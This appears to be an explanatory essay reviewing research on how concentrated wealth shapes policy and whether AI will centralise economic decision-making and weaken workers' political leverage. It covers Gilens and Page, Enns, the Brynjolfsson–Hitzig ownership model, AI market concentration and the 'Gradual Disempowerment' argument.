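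Experiments on whether social media algorithms change political attitudes have had mixed results. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. After three months they found no clear change in political attitudes. Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X in 2023 (published in *Nature* in 2026). Users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see after it was turned off. This may explain why the Meta experiment, which only turned algorithms off, found no clear change.

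The X experiment measures the effect of an algorithm but does not establish that X's owner intended that effect. These experiments suggest that an owner could move opinion on particular issues, which might be enough in a close election. None of them supports the stronger claim, made by the economist Mordecai Kurz in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, that X and Meta, each controlled by one billionaire, can decisively affect any election.

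### Whose preferences does policy follow?

These accounts describe how the rich could influence policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to measure whether they do. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support at the median income and at the 90th percentile (about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars). They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

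Gilens and Page tested support from average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups separately, and each predicted whether a proposed policy change was adopted. When they put all three in one model, the influence of average citizens almost disappeared. With the other two held constant, a change had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 per cent as interest groups went from strong opposition to strong support.

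Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because the affluent usually wanted it too. The public got its way much more often when it opposed a change than when it wanted one. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time.

Critics focused mainly on how often the income groups agreed. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data to count who won when majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, there were only 185 such cases, and the middle won 87 of them. The affluent won 53 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. According to the Institute for Free Speech, their victories did not consistently lead to conservative policies.

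Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) points out, on Gilens's behalf, that counting majorities has its own weakness. The American system is biased against change, so a policy needs much more than a bare majority to have a good chance of being adopted. A count that treats 51 per cent and 80 per cent support as the same therefore misses some of a group's influence. A group that opposes change more often than another will also win more often for that reason alone.

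Gilens had used another method in his earlier work, looking only at policies on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. Outcomes on these policies followed the preferences of the affluent and seemed to ignore everyone else's. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the method itself can produce this result.

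Policies that the affluent support more than the poor do are more likely to become law than policies that the poor support more. Because of how these two sets of policies are defined, the poor's support tends to be lower in the first set. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor are more likely to become law, but this relationship disappears when the sets are combined, an example of Simpson's paradox.

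Enns tested the idea by simulating policies on which both groups had equal influence and then applying Gilens's method to them.

| Data and method | Estimate for the 10th income percentile | Estimate for the 90th income percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real policies, Gilens's method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated policies, equal influence, Gilens's method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real policies, adjusted for which group was more supportive | 0.33 | 0.31 |
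| Simulated policies, only the affluent have influence, corrected by matching | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the two groups have equal influence, yet the result nearly matches Gilens's finding. The last row shows that a corrected method couldn't establish equal influence either. It would find that the government responded to both groups even if the government listened only to the affluent, because the groups' opinions are so similar. Support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. Enns concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows. He argues that the combined model in Gilens and Page doesn't solve the problem, because its results depend heavily on an estimate of measurement error that is probably too large.

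Enns finds that policy responds to both the public as a whole and business groups when he includes both. His estimates, 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, are not statistically different. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence on policy therefore looks wrong, or at least unproven.

One pattern still favours people with higher incomes. Among policies with the same support from the affluent, those that the poor like less are more likely to pass. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to Gilens's conclusion. Enns replied that politicians could hardly be tracking the gap between two groups' opinions, and that the affluent gain nothing when a policy most of them oppose becomes law.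 For example, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Something else must make such policies easier to pass, and Enns suggests billionaires, large corporations or politicians' own views.

None of these figures can measure the influence of billionaires. Gilens and Page argue that the opinions of the truly rich probably differ from those of average citizens in the same direction as the opinions of the affluent, but by more. In one survey, the opinions of the top 2 per cent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 per cent than to the average. Enns replies that a household at the 90th percentile could be two schoolteachers, whose opinions and influence are a poor guide to a billionaire's.

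### What does a contribution buy?

The American economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why interest groups spent so little on politics if the spending could get them so much. In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argue that most contributions are a form of participation, which people enjoy and can afford more of as their incomes rise, rather than purchases of policy. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculate that campaign contributions had not risen appreciably as a share of national income in over a century. They also report that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. When they allowed for differences between legislators and their constituents, the link between money and votes nearly disappeared.

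This fits Goldberg and Maggi's estimate that contributions carry little weight. But recorded votes come late in policymaking, and a donor might get more by having a clause added to a bill or keeping a proposal from reaching a vote. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan pointed out in 2013 that a group can also influence a politician by threatening to fund her opponent. If the threat works, the group doesn't spend the money, so it never appears in the data.

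Even small contributions seem to buy access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised experiment on the question. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns, and chose at random which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Of the offices that expected ordinary constituents, only 2.4 per cent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a press account on the Election Law Blog. Of those told to expect donors, 12.5 per cent did.

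Random assignment rules out the possibility that donors got meetings because they were better informed or better connected. But even donors got meetings with only about one office in eight, and the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman infer that big donors must get access much more easily, since the people in the experiment were not rich or well known. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

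Political spending has also grown since 2003. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections if they acted independently of candidates, and a later ruling let people give unlimited sums to groups that spend independently. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election. The theory that giving is like consumption can explain some of this spending, since someone with hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to spend that much for personal satisfaction. But studies of ordinary contributions provide little evidence about what a donor can obtain by giving on that scale.

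### Does market power add to personal wealth?

Luigi Zingales, an economist in Chicago, argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that large companies can use their money to gain political power, then use that power to protect the source of the money. He called this loop the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Kurz makes a similar argument about technology firms. He estimates that monopoly profits made up about 25 per cent of American corporate income in recent decades, compared with a peak of 31 per cent between 1870 and 1914. But these profits only indicate how much companies could spend on politics.

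*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) studies what companies actually spend on political influence when their markets become more concentrated. It starts from a version of the Grossman and Helpman model. In an invented example, two competing firms earn 16 each and would earn 36 if they merged. A regulation that keeps out foreign rivals raises the price customers will pay by 3 a unit. The competing firms would then earn 25 each, a gain of 18 between them, whereas the merged firm would earn 56.25, a gain of 20.25. Competition passes some of the benefit of a favourable rule on to customers, so a merged firm has more reason to lobby for one. It also has no rival that could benefit from the lobbying without paying for it, which is the problem Olson described.

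The researchers followed American listed companies from 1999 to 2017. If two firms merged during that time, their lobbying spending was added together from the start of the period, so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase. The first analysis compared each group of firms before and after a merger, allowing for size and industry trends. The second used waves of mergers across the whole economy, which affect some companies more than others, to reduce the risk that an unseen factor driving both mergers and lobbying would distort the results.

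The average merger increased lobbying spending by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15 to 35 per cent. The effect was larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Companies were also more likely to set up their first lobbying office. Contributions by their political action committees rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and not all of these estimates were statistically significant. There was little sign that firms had increased lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved.

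The study gives good evidence that mergers increase lobbying, but it doesn't measure whether the lobbying worked. In 2023, Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying spending. This is compatible with the merger study's finding, since a merger can increase one company's lobbying while its rivals and trade associations also lobby more. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration* called an early version of the merger study too preliminary for competition authorities to rely on.

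Companies and rich individuals spend money on politics differently and have different aims. Businesses accounted for 87 per cent of American lobbying spending in 2019, according to Cowgill and colleagues. Most election money comes from individuals, according to Ansolabehere's *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (2013). He thinks most of them give to support a party or cause they believe in rather than as an investment. Gilens and Page were surprised to find no correlation between the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of business groups. The affluent mostly wanted less public spending, while arms makers, hospitals and farm groups lobbied for more in their own fields.

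Market concentration therefore probably adds to the effect of personal wealth, mainly by giving companies more reason to seek favourable rules for their industry. A monopoly owned by millions of pension savers would have the same reason to lobby against competitors as one owned by a billionaire. Breaking up the monopoly would reduce that incentive but leave existing fortunes intact. A founder who had sold all her shares could still finance a campaign or buy a newspaper.

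The evidence is strongest for influence through organised interests, because it covers who organises, who gets a hearing and, less securely, which policies pass. Evidence on the media's influence is good for particular owners and audiences, but not for the outcomes of whole elections. Most of the evidence on investors' veto and the recapture of lost power comes from individual countries, where other causes are hard to rule out. The influence of the very richest individuals matters most to the argument about AI fortunes, but no study has yet measured it well. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) describes extreme wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital, which makes its influence hard to isolate.

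## 2021 to 2026: whether AI moves knowledge and control to the centre

Since 2021, economists have disagreed about whether AI removes the limit that dispersed knowledge places on economic concentration.

### Moving the information instead of the decision

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded two AI companies, gave an early warning in *Big AI Can Centralize Decision-Making and Power, and That's a Problem* (2021). They start from the idea that whoever makes a decision should have the information needed for it. Firms used to achieve this mostly by letting the person with the information decide. Computer networks made it cheaper to send the information to head office instead.

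For most of the twentieth century, a grocer knew best which flavours of ice cream sold in the neighbourhood. In the 1990s Walmart, the largest American retailer, built systems that tracked sales at the till and deliveries from each supplier. Brynjolfsson and Ng think it likely that a database at its Arkansas headquarters now holds more detail about yesterday's purchases of peppermint ice cream than the typical local grocer knows. AI can also use such data to make decisions. A person reads and reasons at perhaps 50 or 60 bits a second, so even a small firm has to divide its decisions among several people, but a computer can make thousands of decisions a second.

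In the early 1970s, Chile tried to run its factories with far less. Project Cybersyn sent figures on raw materials and productivity by telex to a single mainframe in Santiago, where a simulation produced instructions for the factories. Chile abandoned the project in 1973, the year of its military coup, so we can learn as little from it as from the Soviet network about whether such a system could work.

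Brynjolfsson and Ng also expected the AI industry to become concentrated. A better product attracts more users, whose behaviour provides more data, which improves the product further. Web search worked this way, and users had little reason to choose a search engine that was even slightly worse.

They distinguish centralised operations from centralised decisions. Several companies can share one facility, and rival telephone networks can connect to each other, so regulators can keep owners independent without losing the benefits of scale. This is harder when one AI system makes better decisions than any of the people meant to oversee it. Overruling it would probably make things worse, at least by the measure it was built to improve.

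### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned this argument into a formal model in September 2025. They use an established theory of why firms own assets, in which the owner of an asset has the right to decide how it is used. That right strengthens the owner's bargaining position, which gives the owner more reason to put in effort.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. They first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they produce, then divide the proceeds.

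The two managers and headquarters divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which is the average of what each adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the managers cannot work as a pair without headquarters. In a sixth of the orders, she joins when only headquarters is present. In the remaining third, she joins last.

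Everyone receives only part of what their effort produces, so everyone puts in too little. The more efficient form of ownership is the one that gives them stronger incentives overall, and which one that is depends on two quantities. Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available.

- The coordination gain, λ, is what the same effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example because it can plan their supplies jointly. It is at least 1.
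- Local autonomy, α, is what the effort is worth when the manager owns her café and runs it without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's incentive from these smaller groups is λ/6. If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2. The part that comes from the full group of three is the same either way. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination would have to make her effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be more efficient even when λ is below this threshold.

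So far the model has assumed that anyone can run a café. To represent Hayek's argument, it now assumes that a café produces nothing without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but is working with only one manager, the second café is useless, so coordination adds nothing. The manager's incentive from the smaller groups falls from λ/6 to 1/6. If she owns her café, she still has 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, so local ownership is more efficient however large λ would otherwise be.

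AI changes this result if it can record what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways software can do this: by digitising written records, by learning skills from watching experts at work, and by finding patterns that no person would have noticed, as in fraud detection. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

### Ten cafés and a busy headquarters

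Simon's point was that headquarters might have all the information and still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this limit by assuming that headquarters can process information about only K of the N managers' cafés. Under central ownership, only those K cafés benefit from coordination.

With more managers, there are more possible groups containing headquarters and some but not all of them. The model gives these groups a combined weight of Φ = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). Under central ownership, the incentives of all the managers from these groups add up to KΦλ, because the cafés that headquarters cannot process contribute nothing. Under local ownership, each of the N managers gets Φ from these groups and α/2 from being able to work alone. Central ownership is therefore more efficient if

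KΦλ > N(Φ + α/2).

Dividing both sides by KΦ and substituting for Φ gives

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and K = 2, this is the earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3α. The table shows how large the coordination gain must be in a chain of ten cafés.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
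| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

If headquarters can process information from only two of the ten cafés and managers could achieve little alone, coordination must make effort more than six times as valuable, but if it can process information from all ten, a gain of about 24 per cent is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K because models can take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once and look up relevant records in much larger collections. This relaxes the limit Simon had in mind, though reading more pages does not guarantee better decisions.

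The formula for larger chains assumes that headquarters and a group of independent owners gain nothing from coordinating unless every owner takes part. If smaller groups of owners could get the same gain by working with headquarters, the threshold in the bottom row for α = 0.2 would be 12 instead of 1.24. The case for central ownership is therefore much weaker wherever independent businesses can coordinate through contracts or a shared platform.

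### From an efficient firm to a powerful one

The model shows which form of ownership is efficient inside a firm, but not how many firms there will be. A hundred café chains could each take decisions away from their managers and still compete for customers and staff.

It also assumes that the managers can never act together without headquarters. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out much of what gives workers leverage. Real franchise owners form associations, and employees form unions. Managers who together refused to let software record their work could bargain for a share of the gain from centralisation, even if none could do so alone.

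To link economic concentration to political power, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rely on other research, including Grossman and Helpman's lobbying model and Gilens and Page's findings on policy, which Enns has since disputed. They also suggest that if machines take over judgements that people used to make, people may have less reason to invest in education, which tends to go with political participation and stable democracy. They call the size of this effect an open question.

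They also consider several reasons why some decisions would stay local. People are still better at some tasks that depend on touch or on reading faces, and they often cope better with rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on Mars has to make some decisions without waiting for Earth. Laws may require a licensed doctor or pilot, and many people would want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They presented the paper at a workshop on transformative AI, and Hitzig lists OpenAI as an affiliation on the slides. In those slides, they concede that some knowledge is hard to record but add that this objection "fights the premise of the workshop". Their conclusion therefore holds only if AI becomes transformative.

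### Cookies, supermarkets and superstar firms

The clearest examples of centralised decisions come from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie stores, used a central computer system to forecast each store's customer numbers. Managers received instructions from the system on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

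Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was generating orders for each store, and managers at headquarters chose what the stores would stock. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe Walmart's arrival in Independence, Iowa. In 1985, its first full year there, Walmart sold $10 million of goods, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Most of Walmart's sales evidently replaced sales at other shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. But this store opened before Walmart had the satellite network, and Walmart also had low prices and a wide range of goods, so the case cannot show how much its information systems mattered.

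In the United States, single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from roughly half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, according to figures Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses.

The growth of national chains was the main reason retail became more concentrated nationally after 1990. If a chain opens a store and no local shop closes, shoppers in that town have more choice, even though the national market has become more concentrated. But decisions about what to stock and whom to hire may have moved far from the town. The growth of chains can therefore increase local competition for customers while reducing the number of people who make these decisions.

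Other industries have also become more concentrated. Across the American private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. In 2020, David Autor, David Dorn and three other economists linked this to the rise of superstar firms, which are more productive than their rivals and spend a smaller share of their income on workers. When such firms grow, the national labour share can fall even if it stays the same in every firm. If half of an industry's income goes to a firm that pays 70 per cent of it to workers and half to a firm that pays 50 per cent, the industry's labour share is 60 per cent. If the second firm grows to take four fifths of the income, the labour share falls to 54 per cent.

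Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than employees. This correlation alone does not show that technology made them grow, because successful firms can also afford more software. But one line of research found that large software investments came before gains in market share, which is some evidence that the technology contributed.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI existed. Brynjolfsson and Ng attribute most of the recent centralisation in the United States to other causes, such as the high cost of developing software that is then cheap to copy, network effects, deregulation and weaker enforcement of competition law. The evidence therefore shows that earlier computers helped some head offices take over decisions, but not how much further AI will centralise decision-making.

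Direct evidence about AI is limited. In one experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and the shop lost money after Claude made some very bad decisions. That result applies to a 2025 model, and later models are much more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI move authority away from local managers.

### Knowledge can also move outwards

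Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, published *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* in reply to the paper. He points out that much of the valuable knowledge in a franchise, such as expertise in marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the local work often follows a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a large company could once afford, and she might then no longer need the franchise.

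Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction but think headquarters will keep the advantage where coordination matters a lot. In their formula, if AI let headquarters process all ten cafés but also raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold would be 1.98. This is well above 1.24, so many chains with a modest coordination gain would do better with independent owners. But it is also well below 6.22, the threshold when headquarters could process only two cafés. AI could therefore empower local managers a great deal and still, on balance, favour central ownership.

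Goldfarb's second argument is that coordination often doesn't require a single owner, although the formula assumes it does. Millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, which sells software for online shops, to handle payments and deliveries while making their own business decisions. Independent owners like these can get the coordination gain without giving up their shops.

These sellers are still partly dependent on the marketplace, however. It can change its fees, remove a seller and see what everyone sells. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission not to use sellers' private data in its own retail business. The Commission had been concerned that Amazon could use what sellers had learned about demand to compete with them. A seller who can move her shop to another platform has much more protection than one whose customers all use Amazon.

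Goldfarb also argues that AI lets one person do work that used to take a team. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as two-person teams without it. A result for teams that small does not show that one person can replace a department. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, David Autor notes that people once expected computers to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone information, but the opposite happened because elite experts kept making the decisions. He thinks AI could let more workers make some of those decisions, such as medical ones that only doctors make now.

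Who controls the system partly determines whether that raises workers' pay or independence. A nurse who makes a diagnosis with her employer's software has a more skilled job, but the employer can record every case and may later need her less. A self-employed nurse using a system she chose would keep more control over what it learned from her.

Goldfarb's third argument is that AI is likely to spread quickly. By late 2024, about 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, a faster early uptake than the personal computer or the internet had. He adds that wide access makes cyberattacks and misinformation easier, so decentralisation is not always an improvement.

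Both sides mention the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will make a one-person billion-dollar company possible. Goldfarb says this could be an example of radical decentralisation, because an individual could compete with large corporations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as a further step towards centralisation. It could be both, because many such companies would make markets less concentrated, but each would pay its profits to one owner and no wages to anyone else.

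### Planning an economy with AI

Even if AI can move a company's knowledge to its headquarters, it may not let a government plan a whole economy. Acemoglu (2023) doubts that it could, even with all the data and computing power planners might want. Hayek was concerned with how people adapt to change, which involves creating new information as well as using existing information. A system trained on past records would not contain a café manager's idea for a dish nobody has tried. AI may eventually produce good ideas of its own, but someone would still have to try them out.

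Acemoglu's stronger objection is about power. By his figure, a famine in the early 1930s killed five million Ukrainians. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, rather than miscalculating how much food people needed. Better data would have made Stalin more effective without giving him any reason to spare people.

A government that mainly wants to stay in power needs only enough information to find its opponents and collect what it wants. AI could provide that information before it could plan an economy as well as a market does.

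Acemoglu also worried that private companies would centralise information. In the Khaleej Times version of his article, he writes that Google and Microsoft were leading AI development and that much of humanity might get its information from the same model. He concludes that people who share Hayek's preference for decentralisation may now have to support regulation, which Hayek's followers usually opposed.

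### Is the AI industry a natural monopoly?

Goldfarb's optimism depends on several AI companies continuing to compete. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and another $100 million to answer all customers' questions. One company could serve everyone for $1.1 billion, while two would spend $2.1 billion because each must train its own model. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of answering questions, neither would recover the $1 billion it spent on training.

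Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced better models than the original version. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking reported that updates had reduced the cost of generating output by 92 per cent, and that some observers thought leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. It compared this to a market in which firms undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of serving one more customer, but warned that the rising cost of training could still lead to concentration.

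*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that competition will last. It counts only three or four companies developing the most advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. But other companies, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, release models that would have been among the best about six months earlier. These models are much cheaper to train, and many are free to use. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

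Followers can keep up because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If ten times as much computing reduces a model's errors by a fifth, a model trained with $1 billion of computing would make 8 errors for every 10 made by a model trained with $100 million. Training methods also improve, so the leader's result costs less to reproduce each year.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the idea, central to Brynjolfsson and Ng's warning, that having more users leads to an unbeatable advantage in data. Since late 2024, developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises difficult tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Progress now depends more on building good practice environments than on having the most users. This may change if models start to learn more from the work they do for customers.

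Estimates of how far open models lag behind have varied. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and about three months a year later. A fixed gap matters more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks the best model can complete doubles every four months, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long. Such a model may be good enough for a restaurant's accounts, but not for designing the next generation of AI or defending a bank against the newest cyberattacks.

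Fast followers could also reduce the number of leaders. If customers can soon get nearly the same product free, a company that spends billions on a new model has only a few months to earn the money back. Some companies may give up, leaving fewer firms at the frontier even while older models remain cheap. This is partly why Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power can be useful. They compare it to a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly to make up for the cost of inventing, and they warn that price controls could discourage investment.

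Their argument covers only general-purpose AI models and deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, which often have fewer suppliers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly in advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly in the machines that print their finest circuits. It also notes that the US Department of Justice was investigating Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, over alleged monopolistic practices. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google now competes with Nvidia by designing its own chips. But Google also develops AI models and rents out computing power, so competing with Nvidia extends its own reach.

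Users of open-weight models still depend on these suppliers. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so most businesses would rent computing from a cloud company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the largest cloud providers, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. If models become cheap and interchangeable, much of the profit could go to whoever owns the scarce chips and data centres.

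Other industries could centralise even if AI developers compete with each other. A café chain's headquarters and its café managers can both use a cheap model, but headquarters may gain more from it. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a possible future in which AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly power but are still immensely powerful.

Governments can benefit from competition too. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic as a supplier and made an agreement with OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate strategy of keeping several suppliers and being able to threaten to exclude any of them. A government with a choice of suppliers is harder for any one AI company to control. It is also harder to restrain, because if one developer refuses to let officials use its models for a particular purpose, they can ask another.

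## 2022 to 2026: the argument that labour displacement removes a check on power

AI companies may all sell software that takes over people's work, even if they keep competing. Since 2022, several economists and AI researchers have argued that this would weaken most people politically, whichever company led the market, because they would lose the leverage their labour gives them.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

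Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, distinguished automation, where a machine does what a person already does, from augmentation, where a machine lets people do things they could not do before. He argued that people whom machines augment remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help to produce, while people whose work a machine can copy lose bargaining power in politics as well as over wages. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by how well it could imitate a person. Brynjolfsson thought researchers and businesses had pursued such imitation too eagerly.

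He accepted that a fully automated economy could share its wealth with everyone. But the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the technology and could do little if those people later decided to pay them less. He defined the trap as an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem, since in Acemoglu and Robinson's model people outside the elite can at least threaten a revolt in some years.

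Brynjolfsson argued that augmentation mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries. The median wage for an hour's work has grown more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He cites a figure that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Automation also offers less than it seems to. If an inventor had automated every task that people did in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine.

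He still expected there to be too much automation, partly because it is easier to plan. A researcher trying to copy a human skill already knows that the task is possible, and a manager can use a machine for one task without reorganising the business. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company.

The distinction is hard to apply. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is a worker with a bulldozer, who earns more than one with a shovel. But the bulldozer may also replace fifty workers who use shovels. Whether workers as a group gain depends on how much more digging customers buy when its price falls, which the bulldozer's designer cannot control. Similarly, an engineer who builds software to help nurses cannot stop a hospital from using it to employ fewer of them.

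Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*, concentrates on the political consequences of labour displacement, which it treats as a separate danger from fake videos and misinformation. It describes a feedback loop in which populism as well as elite influence weakens democracy, so democracy could suffer while displaced workers still had political power. They might use that power to elect someone who dismantled democracy, and this could happen long before machines did most of the work.

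Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, had been less pessimistic. He also expected AI to set owners and highly skilled workers apart from everyone else, which could make democracies less stable. But he thought economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond might limit the damage. Bell and Korinek also believe that good policy could prevent the worst outcomes, but they worry more than Boix does that inequality will weaken governments before those governments act.

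### What a falling labour share does to incomes

This example uses invented numbers to show how the labour share affects the income share of the richest 1 per cent. Suppose they receive 10 per cent of all wages and 35 per cent of all income from capital. If the labour share is L, their share of national income is 0.10 × L + 0.35 × (1 − L).

| Labour share | Top 1%'s wages, as a share of national income | Top 1%'s capital income, as a share of national income | Top 1%'s total share |
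|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 4% | 21% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 31.5% | 32.5% |

The top 1 per cent gain in the table because income moves from wages, which are spread fairly widely, to capital, whose ownership is more concentrated. This happens without anyone becoming a better investor or taking over anyone else's property. Each 10-point fall in the labour share adds 2.5 points to the top 1 per cent's share of income, which can never exceed 35 per cent.

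The richest group's share of national income could go higher if they saved their extra income and bought more assets. If they came to receive half of all capital income and the labour share were 10 per cent, they would have 46 per cent of national income. But if they received only 10 per cent of capital income, the same as their share of wages, they would have 10 per cent of national income whatever the labour share.

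The effect on people with few assets is much larger. Suppose the poorer half of the population receives 20 per cent of wages and 2 per cent of capital income. If the labour share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, their share of national income falls from 12.8 to 3.8 per cent. The economy would have to grow to about 3.4 times its original size to keep their incomes where they were. Transformative AI may make that possible, so they would not necessarily become poorer. But even if their incomes held up, they could have much less influence relative to the richest.

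*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose their say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, the worse case, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI businesses had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

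### What states need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest account of the leverage link. Kulveit and his co-authors, most of them AI researchers, argue that institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. The first is that people act deliberately to influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that states and businesses cannot function without people's work and thought. The authors think people overlook this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

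In this argument, a state needs three things from its people. It needs taxes, so it gains when people are educated and productive. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may turn on a government that harms the communities they come from. And it needs people to write, interpret and enforce the law, which leaves room for judgement and mercy. AI could reduce the need for people in all three areas while making the state better at surveillance and predicting protests.

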